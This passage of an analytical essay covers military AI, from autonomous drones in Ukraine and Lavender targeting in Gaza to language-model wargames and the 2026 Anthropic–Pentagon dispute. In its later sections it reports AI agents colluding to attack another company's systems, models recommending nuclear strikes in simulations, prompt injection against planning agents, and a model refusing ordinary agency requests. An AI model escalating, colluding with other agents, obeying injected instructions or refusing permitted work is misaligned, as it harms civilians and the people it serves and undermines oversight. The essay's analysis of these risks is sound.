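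The missing antennas show that nobody could have intervened, but not that the software chose a target, because a drone using stored pictures to fly to a fixed point would not need an antenna either. The code is much stronger evidence, but it reached the public through Ukrainian officials, and the wreckage that New York Times reporters photographed came from other drones. There is therefore stronger evidence that Russia was using target-selection software than there is for the account of this drone's last seconds.

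Ruberry (2026) reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that experts quoted in the press think the three were the first people Russia killed with no human in the loop. Dubow (2026) is more cautious in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, writing that it "may be the first case". It would be a first only for AI, since landmines have killed people for generations without anyone approving each death.

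The strike fits badly into the categories that governments agreed on in Geneva. The chair of those talks said that a weapon falls outside the definition when people choose the specific group of targets themselves. A drone sent to one named petrol station might therefore fall outside it, even if the software picks the tank. The fatal error was also in how the drone flew, so a test of how well the software recognised tanks would have missed it. But the people who launched the drone can hardly claim that the deaths were unforeseeable, because they sent explosives to a petrol station in a city on a drone they could not recall.

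The Ukrainian account concerns a test near Bakhmut in about 2024. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told *New Scientist* that ten quadcopters flew to the front and switched to a mode called "Terminator", with no link to anyone. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. According to UNITED24 Media, operators checked afterwards with piloted drones and found that the quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers, and one truck". Even if each target took a separate drone, these hits account for only about three of the ten. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the story, notes that nobody knows how well the drones performed compared with human pilots.

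Ukraine's official position is less clear. UNITED24 Media reports that defence ministry rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target in the final stage of an interception, but also that Ukraine has no official policy on AI-driven autonomous weapons. In Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026), Ukrainian soldiers say that people still decide whether to attack. The former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov says Ukrainian forces have been testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. The ministry could consistently prohibit such systems in general and allow them in trials, but outsiders cannot tell where the trials end.

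### What the jammers did over Kyiv

On 2 December 2026, Russia attacked Kyiv and its suburbs with 29 jet-powered drones in daylight. The attack killed nine people, injured 47, and damaged four blocks of flats, the National Opera House and the German embassy. Kyiv has separate jammers against satellite navigation and radio control. In The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026), Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said that with both sets working, the drones relied on their own guidance systems and attacked "essentially 'anywhere'".

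Beskrestnov added that Shahed drones are normally programmed to search for a target until they run out of fuel if they lose remote guidance, but that Russia used a different program that day. Skuratov (2026) reports in *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей*, a summary of a Financial Times report, that the next day a drone hit the roof of a shopping centre and killed at least four people. Analysts and Ukrainian officials told the newspaper that a jammed drone with this kind of guidance might strike any building in the city.

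Ukrainian officials have an obvious interest in how people see these attacks, and scattered damage alone doesn't show whether the software chose targets badly or commanders didn't care what it chose. This distinction matters less under the foreseeability principle. Russian commanders knew that Kyiv had jammers. If they also knew that jammed drones would attack whatever the software found, they could foresee strikes on civilian buildings. If they never asked what the drones would do when jammed, they should have.

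Cheap weapons make such errors easier for an attacker to accept. The Molfar study argues that even a 25% error rate would not matter to the attacker, because the number of drones makes up for it. Suppose each drone independently has a 75% chance of hitting the right target. Four drones then have a 99.6% chance of hitting it at least once, but also a 68% chance that at least one goes wrong. In a raid of 29 drones, about seven would go wrong, and in a city those would hit people, even if the attacker regards them as waste.

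### Keeping the link, or stopping without it

Jamming ends human control first, because the operator loses sight of the target and the ability to stop the attack at the same time. The drone's behaviour is still foreseeable if it can only continue towards the object he marked, but not once its software starts looking for another target.

A simple remedy is to replace the radio with a cable. Some drones unwind an optical fibre behind them as they fly, so the enemy has no radio signal to jam and the pilot keeps a clear picture until impact. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that such drones now make up 70% of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about 20%. But the cable adds weight, limits range and can snag on trees, so it cannot be used for flights of hundreds of kilometres.

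Long-range drones can instead relay the signal to one another in a mesh network, so jamming a single link does not cut off the operator. Moroziuk (2026), in *'Very difficult to defeat'*, describes Russian drones over Kyiv that carry cameras and use such networks for precision strikes. These networks preserve human control quite well, but control guarantees little by itself, since an operator with a perfect picture can still choose to attack a block of flats. Satellite links are vulnerable to interruptions. Ukraine has been intercepting more jet-powered drones, but Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) warns that disruptions to Starlink, the American satellite internet service, threaten that progress.

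The remaining remedy is to decide beforehand what a weapon does when it loses contact. It can continue to a marked military target, fly to an empty place, or disarm itself. The Shahed's standard program, as Beskrestnov describes it, is about the worst choice. At 300 kilometres an hour, a drone with ten minutes of fuel left can fly 50 kilometres, so any limit its commander had set on the search area has little effect. Some missions will fail because of a safe default, and commanders under pressure will want to change it. Engineers can make that harder by denying operators access to the setting.

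### Volume: Lavender in Gaza

In Gaza, the communications worked and people formally approved the strikes, but officers who took part said that too little attention went into those approvals. +972's *‘Lavender’*, an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, described software that marked people as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that the army relied on Lavender almost completely in the first weeks of the war, and that it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, along with their homes, for possible air strikes.

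The officers did not have to examine why the software had picked a person, or the raw intelligence behind the choice. One source described people as a "rubber stamp" who spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was male (reprinted in Longreads, 2024). *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) reports that they did this even though they knew the software was wrong in about 10% of cases.

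That figure came from a manual check of several hundred names, after which the army approved sweeping use of the lists. The check was a weak basis for that decision. If the sample contained 300 names, the true error rate could plausibly have been between about 7% and 13%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people out of 37,000. The check also measured only whether a person belonged to an armed group, not whether he was at home, who was with him, or whether killing him was worth the civilian deaths.

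Checking a target's sex could catch a mistake only when the software had picked a woman. If the software confused a fighter with a male cousin who had inherited his phone, the cousin passed the check.

A proper check was also feasible. Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Spending an hour on each would take 37,000 hours, which a hundred officers could finish in about 46 eight-hour shifts. The army would have struck more slowly, but it was targeting people's homes, not defending a ship from an incoming attack.

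The Conversation describes +972's reports on two other programs: Habsora, which proposed buildings to bomb "almost automatically", and Where's Daddy?, which alerted the military when a marked person returned home, often to his family. Abraham's sources also said that in the early weeks the army would accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior fighter. If so, many of the deaths resulted from a human policy and would have happened even if the software had never misidentified anyone.

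The Israeli military rejected this account, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and Israeli directives.

The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. A database officially described as an aid can function as a target list if the people using it rarely check further. The military has not published records of how long each approval took or how many names the officers rejected, which would largely settle how they used the database. Six officers described the same practice, which is serious evidence, though they may not have seen every unit. Being marked by the software also did not mean that a strike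 followed.

Fortune (2024) observed that warnings about military AI had focused on autonomous weapons like those in *The Terminator*, whereas Lavender only gave advice. A 2025 study by Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun of SIPRI, which Molfar Intelligence Institute summarises, explains why this difference can almost disappear. The operator makes the final decision, but the software has already selected the options, and the faster it produces them, the less time the operator has for each.

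The sociologist of war Andrew Hoskins goes further, telling UNITED24 Media that keeping a human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument" because operators are nearly always under pressure to defer to the machine. This is too sweeping. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice in roughly one case in twelve, even though they had only seconds to look. His argument is a good reason to distrust hurried approvals, but it doesn't justify distrusting all approvals.

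People therefore lose control when there are too many targets, but they can still largely foresee how the system will behave. An army that has measured an error rate of about 10% can foresee that a list of 37,000 names will include thousands of people wrongly marked. That makes the decision to launch harder to excuse than it would be with an untested system.

The obvious remedy is to limit the number of recommendations to what people can examine. Twenty officers working ten hours a day can examine 400 targets if they spend half an hour on each. If the software proposes 1,000, the other 600 should wait. Commanders will be tempted to shorten the reviews instead, so the minimum time needs to be set by order rather than left to habit. Officers should also see evidence that did not come from the software, because extra time with the software's own evidence does little to help them catch its mistakes.

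### What is documented about Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 moved faster still. American commanders announced more than 1,000 strikes in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Reviewers may have had longer than that for each target, because planners had prepared many of the targets in advance and several teams can work at once.

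On 11 March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, confirmed that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift large amounts of data, and said that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. He did not say which targets the software had proposed or how long anyone spent checking them.

Press reports give more detail but rely on unnamed sources. The Washington Post reported in March that the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that included Anthropic's language model Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. If this is accurate, the software shaped the list that commanders chose from, much as Blanchard and Bruun describe.

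The gravest allegation concerns a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, which a missile struck on the first day. Iranian officials said more than 160 people died, most of them children. According to news reports of a preliminary American inquiry, US forces were responsible and had relied on outdated intelligence about the building, which had once been part of the naval base next door. Democrats in Congress asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school as a target, but the findings reported that month did not establish that it had.

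The school is not a proven case of AI failure, though the old data does not rule out that AI played a part. Software that reads an outdated database quickly and accurately will produce an outdated target, and a person who checks the target against the same database will approve it. As a partial remedy in both cases, the display could show when somebody last looked at the building and block approval if the picture is too old. With a thousand targets in a day, few people would otherwise think to ask how old it is.

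### Adaptation: when a good record stops being useful

A weapon is tested against an enemy who has not yet seen it in use, so the results start to go out of date once the enemy has. In 2022 Ukrainian forces built wooden copies of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, and according to the Washington Post, Russia soon fired at least ten cruise missiles at them. If a weapon hits what it aims at nine times in ten, and the enemy puts out three convincing decoys for every real launcher, the chance that a shot destroys a launcher falls from 90% to 22.5%, although the weapon has not changed.

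In the air war over Ukraine, each side keeps making such changes in response to the other. Ukraine jammed satellite navigation, and Russia gave its Geran drones stored map images to steer by (Murdoch, 2026, *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*). Russia's guided bombs also became much more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming. Researchers cited in Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) attribute this to satellite-guidance upgrades. What a Ukrainian crew had learned in 2025 about how far a jammer would push a bomb off course would have been wrong a year later.

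Ukraine built interceptor drones, and Russia turned increasingly to faster jet-powered ones. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) follows this escalation through the year. By late September, Ukraine was shooting down 55% of the jet drones. According to documents that President Zelensky described, Russia responded by planning to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027 (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*).

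An old success rate can badly mislead a planner. Someone who relied on the best interceptor figure of 95% would expect one or two of 29 drones to get through. At a success rate of 55%, 13 would get through. The 95% figure is the best performance of interceptors, while the 55% figure is a result for the whole defence against a harder target, but a planner in a hurry could easily use the wrong one.

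Averages can hide the change as well. Suppose a weapon succeeds in 80% of its missions for 25 days, and then the enemy changes tactics and the rate drops to 40%. Five days later, the average for the past 30 days is still 73%. A commander who looks only at the last five days will see the problem if the unit has flown 100 missions. If it has flown only five, two successes out of five could be bad luck.

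The more dangerous effect is on the target profile. If a munition recognises military lorries, the enemy will start moving supplies in civilian vans. The munition will then find fewer targets, and its users will want to add vans to the profile. Each step is understandable, but together they direct the weapon at the kind of vehicle civilians drive. An army may need to accept that the munition has become less useful and leave the targeting of vans to people who can watch where they go.

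Some attackers may be using civilians to speed up their own adaptation. The Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, cited by Kryzhanivska, argues that Russia treats Ukrainian cities as a live test range. He points out that Russia sent some 60 to 65 jet drones at Kyiv in daylight within 48 hours, and he thinks it measures the results using footage that residents post. This is plausible because daylight makes footage clearer, but daytime attacks also frighten more people, and Luzghin himself lists coercion as a purpose.

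Enemy adaptation mainly makes a weapon's behaviour harder to foresee. Operators may be fully able to stop an attack but see no reason to, because they have been trained to expect the weapon to work. Armed forces can limit the damage by giving each approval an expiry date, so that a weapon approved in March needs fresh evidence by June, and by returning to human approval of each target when recent results depart from the expected rate. But frequent retesting slows the updates needed to keep up with the enemy, and the first units to face a new tactic will still be unprepared.

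### Interaction: what nobody tested together

If Beskrestnov's explanation is right, the attack on Kyiv on 2 December also illustrates a different problem, in that drones went into an opera house car park because of how they interacted with the jammers. With a working link, they would have gone where their operators sent them. Russia could test its drones and Ukraine its jammers, but neither could test the two together before the attack. Systems on the same side can also interact dangerously. In 2003, interference between American radars apparently created a phantom missile that led to the loss of an F/A-18.

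Two simple programs can behave absurdly together even when each is easy to predict. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two booksellers offering a textbook on flies for more than a million dollars each. One seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other's set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Either rule would have looked harmless in a test, but together they multiplied the prices by about 1.27 each round, and the more expensive copy eventually reached $23.7 million.

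The same arithmetic could apply to weapons. Suppose one army's automatic border guns fire 1.2 shots for every shot they detect, and the other army's guns fire 1.1. Each exchange multiplies the shooting by 1.32, so after ten exchanges it is 16 times as heavy. If the other army's guns fired only 0.8 shots in reply, the multiplier would be 0.96 and the shooting would slowly die down. Neither army can know which will happen, because each keeps its guns' rate of return fire secret. There is no well-documented case of two autonomous weapons escalating a fight this way, but soldiers have had few opportunities to see one, and opposing systems are becoming more common.

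The same problem can arise within a single force when it uses a swarm, a group of drones that coordinate with each other. Testers have to examine the group as well as its members. Ten drones form 45 pairs that might interfere with each other, and 100 drones form 4,950, before counting groups of three or more. Swarms in use are still modest. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Ukrainian forces had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, usually with three drones. People set the target, and the drones then worked out when to strike.

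The drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia flew in a group but were not transmitting, so they could not have coordinated by radio. Flying without coordination avoids some surprises but creates others. For example, six drones with identical software might all dive at the same tank or all fail to get around the same building.

Foreseeable behaviour and human control are both hard to maintain when autonomous systems respond to each other in combat. Nobody can forecast behaviour that depends on a system they have never seen, and the exchange may be over before a person understands it. Commanders can reduce the risk among their own forces by testing systems together and by keeping them apart in space, time and radio frequency. Against an enemy, they can limit how many shots a system may fire before a person has to authorise more. If automated border guns were firing at each other, this limit would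 stop them at the second or third exchange. It might also stop them from firing during a real attack, which is why officers resist it.

Rivals can sometimes agree on rules for encounters as well. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea to stop their warships and aircraft manoeuvring dangerously close to each other. A similar agreement for uncrewed vessels would be useful in a crisis but would do little once a war had started.

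### Does refusing these weapons cost lives?

Soldiers can fairly reply that they did not choose the jamming or the pace, and that an army that waits for certainty may lose people it could have saved. A pilot who needs seven drones for a hit must stay near the front longer than one who needs two. Every missile saved by a cheap interceptor is available for the next raid, and UNITED24 Media credits interceptors with nearly 30% of Ukraine's aerial kills. In September an adviser to Zelensky warned that Russia had already overtaken Ukraine in AI drones, according to BFM.ru's *В Киеве заявили о технологическом преимуществе России в ИИ-дронах* (2026). Hoskins says that "when facing an existential threat, you will use whatever means possible."

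The reply is strong for terminal guidance and interceptors, where the evidence is also strong. Neither principle forbids these uses, because a person chooses the target in terminal guidance and an interceptor attacks a machine, although falling wreckage can still hurt people below. An army could adopt both technologies in full and still refuse to let software search a town for people to kill.

The argument that refusing weapons that choose their own targets leads to deaths depends mainly on those weapons doing better than pilots, and nobody has published evidence that they do. In the Bakhmut test, ten drones killed about two soldiers and hit a truck. Without comparable results for pilots, it is impossible to tell whether refusing such weapons leads to any deaths.

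Autonomous drones may also kill soldiers on the side that uses them. A drone that attacks everything it sees will attack a lost Ukrainian patrol or a medic as readily as a Russian soldier, and Ukrainian and Russian positions on this front are often intermixed. Suppose a brigade loses one pilot in every 200 piloted missions, and that autonomous drones would spare the pilots but kill one of the brigade's own soldiers in every 100 missions. Switching would double the brigade's losses. The brigade cannot make this comparison without an error rate measured in similar conditions, so the argument that autonomous drones save soldiers' lives depends on the foreseeability principle, as Arkin's argument does.

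Unpredictable drones can help the enemy in other ways. Some Russian drones failed to explode, and Ukrainian experts recovered terrain pictures and a list of the objects the software looked for from their unencrypted computers. Anyone with that list can hide the real objects and build decoys.

The claim that refusal may lose the war is the hardest to answer, because defeat could lead to more civilian deaths than bad drones would. It is also hard to limit, since either side can make it about any weapon. International humanitarian law gives no exemption to a side fighting for survival. If both sides adopt the weapons, much of the advantage may cancel out, while the people living under them remain exposed. But the advantage does not cancel out if only one country holds back, and Ukrainians are entitled to point out that Russia has shown no sign of doing the same.

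A country in that position can still loosen the rules in order of risk and require evidence at each step. It can allow drones to attack other drones first, then vehicles in areas without civilians, and people last, if at all. Ukraine has a stronger claim to necessity than almost any other country, yet its defence ministry still requires a person to verify the target.

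## Applying the principles to language models and AI agents

Large language models are harder to reconcile with the principles of foreseeable behaviour and human control than a program that only recognises tanks, even when they serve as decision-support software, which is their main military use. These models learn from enormous amounts of text how to continue whatever text a user gives them. The Russian drones that Ukrainian experts took apart held a list of the objects their software looked for. Nobody could write such a list for a large language model, because the same model might translate an intercepted call, summarise patrol reports and suggest which bridge to bomb.

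### Why their behaviour is hard to foresee

Legal reviews and conditions of use start from a description of what a system is for. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of functions, so its test results cover only the uses that testers thought of. Good translation scores are weak evidence of how well it chooses bridges. The Pentagon's December 2024 testing manual excludes generative AI, so it does not address this problem.

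Most language models pick each word partly at random, so they can also give different answers to the same question. A change of wording that a staff officer would consider insignificant can change the answer too. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a test in which nine models each played one side in a dispute over a fictional resource. The researchers scripted nine rounds of escalation, let the model decide only the tenth, and varied only the language. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English, as Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026).

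Refusals are no more dependable. Several of the nine models declined to answer when the researchers asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, but all of them answered when the same decision was a move in an academic game. A buyer who tried only the direct question might conclude that the model would never recommend a strike. Models can also refuse when they should help. In 2025 Anthropic's model Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US public health agency, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version.

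Agents add a further difficulty because the user knows the goal but not what the agent will do to reach it. An agent is a model that chooses its own steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools such as a search engine, a database or an email account. In August 2026 the independent evaluator METR reported that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had communicated with one another during a test and joined an attack on another company's systems, so even a leading developer can fail to foresee what a group of its own agents will do.

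### How an agent can shape a commander's decision

Suppose a commander asks a planning agent how to stop the enemy resupplying a town across a river by the next morning. The agent has access to 5,000 recent reports. It works for ten minutes and then gives him a summary, three plans and a draft order.

| Stage | What the agent settles | What the commander sees |
|---|---|---|
| **Gathering intelligence** | Which 60 of the 5,000 reports to read closely | A two-page summary |
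| **Assessing the situation** | Whether the traffic on the east bridge is military | "Mostly military traffic" |
| **Ranking options** | Which of a dozen plans to keep, and how to weigh speed against civilian harm | Three plans, with the agent's favourite on top |
| **Drafting orders** | The weapon, the timing and the wording | An order ready to sign |

He chooses the first plan, to destroy the east bridge at six o'clock. The record will show that he made the decision. But one of the 4,940 reports the agent passed over says that families have been leaving the town across that bridge at dawn, and none of the three plans involves waiting until eight. He would discover this only if he asked, and nothing in front of him gives him a reason to ask.

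Small losses of information add up over many steps. If an agent takes ten steps and each has a 95% chance of preserving an important fact, the fact reaches the commander only about 60% of the time. An officer who checks that the order matches the chosen plan will find nothing wrong, because the mistake happened much earlier.

An agent can also affect events before anyone has made a decision. If it requests a reconnaissance flight to fill a gap in its information, the enemy may see the aircraft and move. If it emails a neighbouring unit to reserve artillery, that unit may reasonably assume the commander has already decided to attack. Agents that read captured files or social media posts are also exposed to prompt injection, in which an enemy hides instructions in the text and the agent follows them.

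Human staffs also filter information, but a commander can learn over months which officers are too optimistic. Copies of one model also have the same blind spots, just as drones running the same software do.

### Wargames with language models

Researchers cannot safely test models in real crises, so they test them in simulated ones. Rivera and colleagues reported the best-known early experiment in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). In each run, one model played all eight fictional nations, choosing diplomatic and military actions over 14 turns, while another model described the consequences. According to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five models tested showed statistically significant initial escalation. Peaceful actions were more common, but most of the models occasionally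 took violent or nuclear ones. Jensen and colleagues add that the escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern, which makes them harder to foresee than a steady tendency to escalate would be.

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and compared them with language models simulating teams in the same crisis. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted with the details of the scenario. They also did not respond meaningfully to differences between opponents.

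These experiments used models that are now several generations old. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as leaders of two nuclear-armed powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. A random accident sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more violent one.

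| Share of games in which the model reached each level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Use of tactical nuclear weapons** | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| **Threat of a strategic nuclear strike** | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| **All-out nuclear war** | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The last row needs careful reading because the accident rule caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, each time escalating a lower, though already extreme, choice. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. In 95% of the games, both sides made nuclear signals, such as putting forces on alert, which is much less serious than using the weapons. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

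The most useful result for a military buyer is that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, but in only 17% (one in six) of its games without one. In one game with a deadline, it showed restraint for 18 turns, then ordered a series of nuclear strikes on the nineteenth, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". A buyer who stopped testing after 18 turns would have approved the model as cautious, and might still have thought it cautious after reading only its description of the strikes. Payne warns that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole change.

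The later study by Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, is much larger but simpler. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about nuclear escalation. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and, in the escalation scenarios, whether the text stressed a threat to that country's survival. Eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

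In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for the Chinese model ERNIE to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model. Most of these answers recommended threats. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Stressing the threat to survival while mentioning a nuclear strike raised the rate for three models.

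When models were given the same escalation prompt five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases. In one example, Meta's Llama recommended threatening conventional force in four answers and using it in the fifth. The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time, so some of the disagreement may come from models favouring a position on the list. This would still be a problem for a commander, because staff also have to list the options in some order.

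*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested even newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on a dispute between allies over Greenland. All eight models escalated more when the prompt emphasised coercion, while emphasising norms greatly reduced escalation. "Escalation" included harsh rhetoric and economic pressure, so the result is not evidence that these models tend towards war. It does suggest that the officer who writes the prompt may unintentionally influence the model's advice.

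### What simulated crises can and cannot show

The percentages from these games do not predict how often a model would recommend nuclear weapons in a real crisis. Models may respond differently to a game than to a real crisis, and some games reward aggression. In the oranium dispute, only the model's side had nuclear weapons, and launching them won the game without risk of retaliation. Payne's games always produced a winner, and he did not have people play the same games for comparison. The models also acted as national leaders, whereas a real headquarters would more likely ask a model for a summary or a list of options.

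How often models choose nuclear use depends a lot on the experiment's design. In the Jensen study, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it more often than any other model, but in only 1.9% of its escalation answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, so a model with a 1.9% chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn would do so at least once in about 26% of games. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 79%. The two versions of Gemini differ, but much of the gap is probably due to the design of Payne's games, which included a rival that keeps escalating, a risk-seeking persona and a contest to win.

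Simulations are better at showing that a model's behaviour is unstable. If its advice changes with the language, a deadline or the order of the options, nobody can claim to foresee that advice without controlling for those things. If a supplier promises that a model never recommends a nuclear strike, one game in which it does is enough to disprove the promise, however artificial the game, while a game in which it doesn't is much weaker evidence that the promise is true.

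### The two uses Anthropic refused

In 2026, Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, entered a legal dispute over whether language models are reliable enough for war. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the dispute began.

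American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed military users to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and the mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

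Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He said the company based its proposals on its knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and was not second-guessing how the military conducts operations. On surveillance, Anthropic thought AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law did not anticipate, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

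The refusal did not cover using software to suggest and rank targets for people to approve, which is how American forces reportedly used Claude in the Iran war. The two sides were therefore arguing about a use the Pentagon said it did not want. In February its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to the radio station WFMD. But the Pentagon could abandon a stated intention more easily than a contract, and Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack.

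### The government's response

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". He said that if it did not, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to national security.

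Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. He accused it of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The formal designation followed in early March.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation. Press reports connected this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

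The fear of remote interference turned out to be unfounded, because Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might sabotage a future version. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing its restrictions and would not have known if the Pentagon broke them.

### Two laws and two rulings

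Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

| | Section 3252, a procurement law | The supply chain security act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| **Court** | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| **What counts as a risk** | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulation of a product by any person, even without a bad motive |
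| **Ruling** | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: exclusion upheld, 2–1 |
| **Latest position** | Set aside, but open to appeal | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

In California, Judge Rita Lin had already ruled for Anthropic in March, at an early stage of the case. In August she found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond. She also rejected the claim that openly insisting on a contract term makes a company a saboteur. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

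The appeals court read the 2018 law more broadly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through training, the majority thought each new version could leave the Pentagon without functions it wanted. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at deception and warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

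Two of the judges had raised the foreseeability principle at the hearing in May, though not by name. Judge Gregory Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Their concern is reasonable, but it applies to every supplier of language models, and it is an odd reason to remove Anthropic, which wanted to keep its model out of autonomous weapons.

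As a result, by December 2026 the Pentagon could in practice keep Claude out of its systems. It had been testing replacement models from OpenAI, Google and xAI since at least June, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

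On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by late November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

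### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The extracts it published allow the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. They prohibit the models from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI later added wording against the intentional surveillance of Americans.

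OpenAI's limit on weapons is much weaker on paper than Anthropic's. If the Pentagon relaxed its policy on human control, OpenAI's limit would relax too, whereas Anthropic's would have stayed the same until both sides renegotiated it. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safety arrangements "safety theater". But OpenAI said it would run its models only in the cloud, with its own safety software and security-cleared staff involved. Anthropic had no comparable technical control. Running models only in the cloud is a practical obstacle to some autonomous weapons, since a jammed drone cannot reach a model in a distant data centre.

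Google's position is less certain because it has published less. Press reports in April 2026 said its classified agreement allowed its models to be used for any lawful government purpose. The agreement reportedly states that the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. The Pentagon has the same freedom to interpret "appropriate" in this agreement as it has in its own directive.

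Outsiders have struggled to check such terms. The Intercept had to sue to obtain records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (Biddle, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, 2026).

### Should a supplier set the limits?

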